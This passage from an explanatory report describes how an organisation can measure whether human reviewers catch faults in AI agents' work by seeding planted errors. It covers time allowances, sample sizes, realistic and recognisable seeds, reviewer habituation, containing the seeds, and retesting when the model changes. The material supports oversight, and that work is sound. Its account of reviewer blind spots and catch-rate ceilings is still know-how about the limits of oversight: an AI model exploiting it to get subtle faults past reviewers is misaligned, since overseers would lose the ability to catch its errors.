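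If the company needs to catch 90% of the faults, none of these allowances is enough, and the results suggest that more time wouldn't help much. The reviewers' catch rate seems to be approaching a ceiling, as in the earlier model of catch rate and time. The company should try to raise that ceiling, for example by giving reviewers a list of the agent's assumptions or an environment for running the code, and repeat the test.

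A company needs about 80 seeded jobs at each time allowance to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true catch rate from 60% to 80%. With 20 at each, it could easily conclude that extra time makes no difference when it helps substantially.

Running this test on finished work would take 200 hours of review, 100 for the 320 seeded jobs in the table and 100 for an equal number of sound jobs. A test of permission prompts, with allowances of 5 to 40 seconds instead of minutes, would take less than three and a half hours in total, so it makes sense to start there. A company with a smaller budget could compare just two allowances, such as its current one and double that.

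The company should also record when reviewers first report each error. If reviewers with the 40-minute allowance reported most of the errors they caught in the first 15 minutes, they were not using the extra time to find more. But reviewers who know they have 40 minutes may start more slowly, so these times can't fully replace the comparison between allowances.

### How seeded errors can mislead

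The result depends on how realistic the planted errors are. Someone asked to invent 80 faults will probably produce obvious ones, such as a deleted file or a missing zero, and reviewers will catch more of these than of silent defects. It is safer to copy faults that the organisation's agents have made, including ones that nobody found until months later, and to report a separate catch rate for each type. Even then, the test leaves out the kinds of fault that nobody has noticed yet.

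Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors. If every seeded payment goes to the same fictional company, people will catch all of them without checking anything else. Before using a set of seeded errors, an organisation can mix them with real ones and ask a few experienced reviewers to identify which are seeded. If they can do so reliably, the set needs more work.

Knowing about the test may also make reviewers more careful. This makes a one-off test unreliable, because they may relax afterwards. With permanent seeding, as at airports, the extra care becomes part of normal working conditions, so the measured catch rate stays relevant. Frequent seeding probably also makes reviewers more alert. If one real prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the organisation seeds one in 100, reviewers see something dangerous about eleven times as often as they otherwise would. Their catch rate may fall if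 the seeding stops.

Hsu and colleagues warn that managers could use such tests to punish people, and they call for labour protections. Punishment could also spoil the results, because a reviewer who fears missing a seed may refuse anything slightly unusual. Reporting results for the team and privately telling each reviewer what they missed would reduce this pressure. The feedback may also be useful in itself, as it seemed to be in the programming study.

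The software also has to keep seeded errors from doing damage. For a permission prompt, it can simply block the command whatever the reviewer answers. A fault planted in a code change is harder to contain, because another developer might copy the code or build on it before the test ends. An organisation should keep such changes in a separate copy of the project and remove them as soon as the reviewer decides.

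Finally, the results can go out of date when the agent changes, because a new model may stop making the faults in the old test and start making subtler ones. Hsu and colleagues would require at least partial retesting after a change that could alter an agent's behaviour. They leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. An organisation can begin to find out by checking, after each real incident, whether the people who approved the faulty work had done worse than their colleagues on similar seeded errors.
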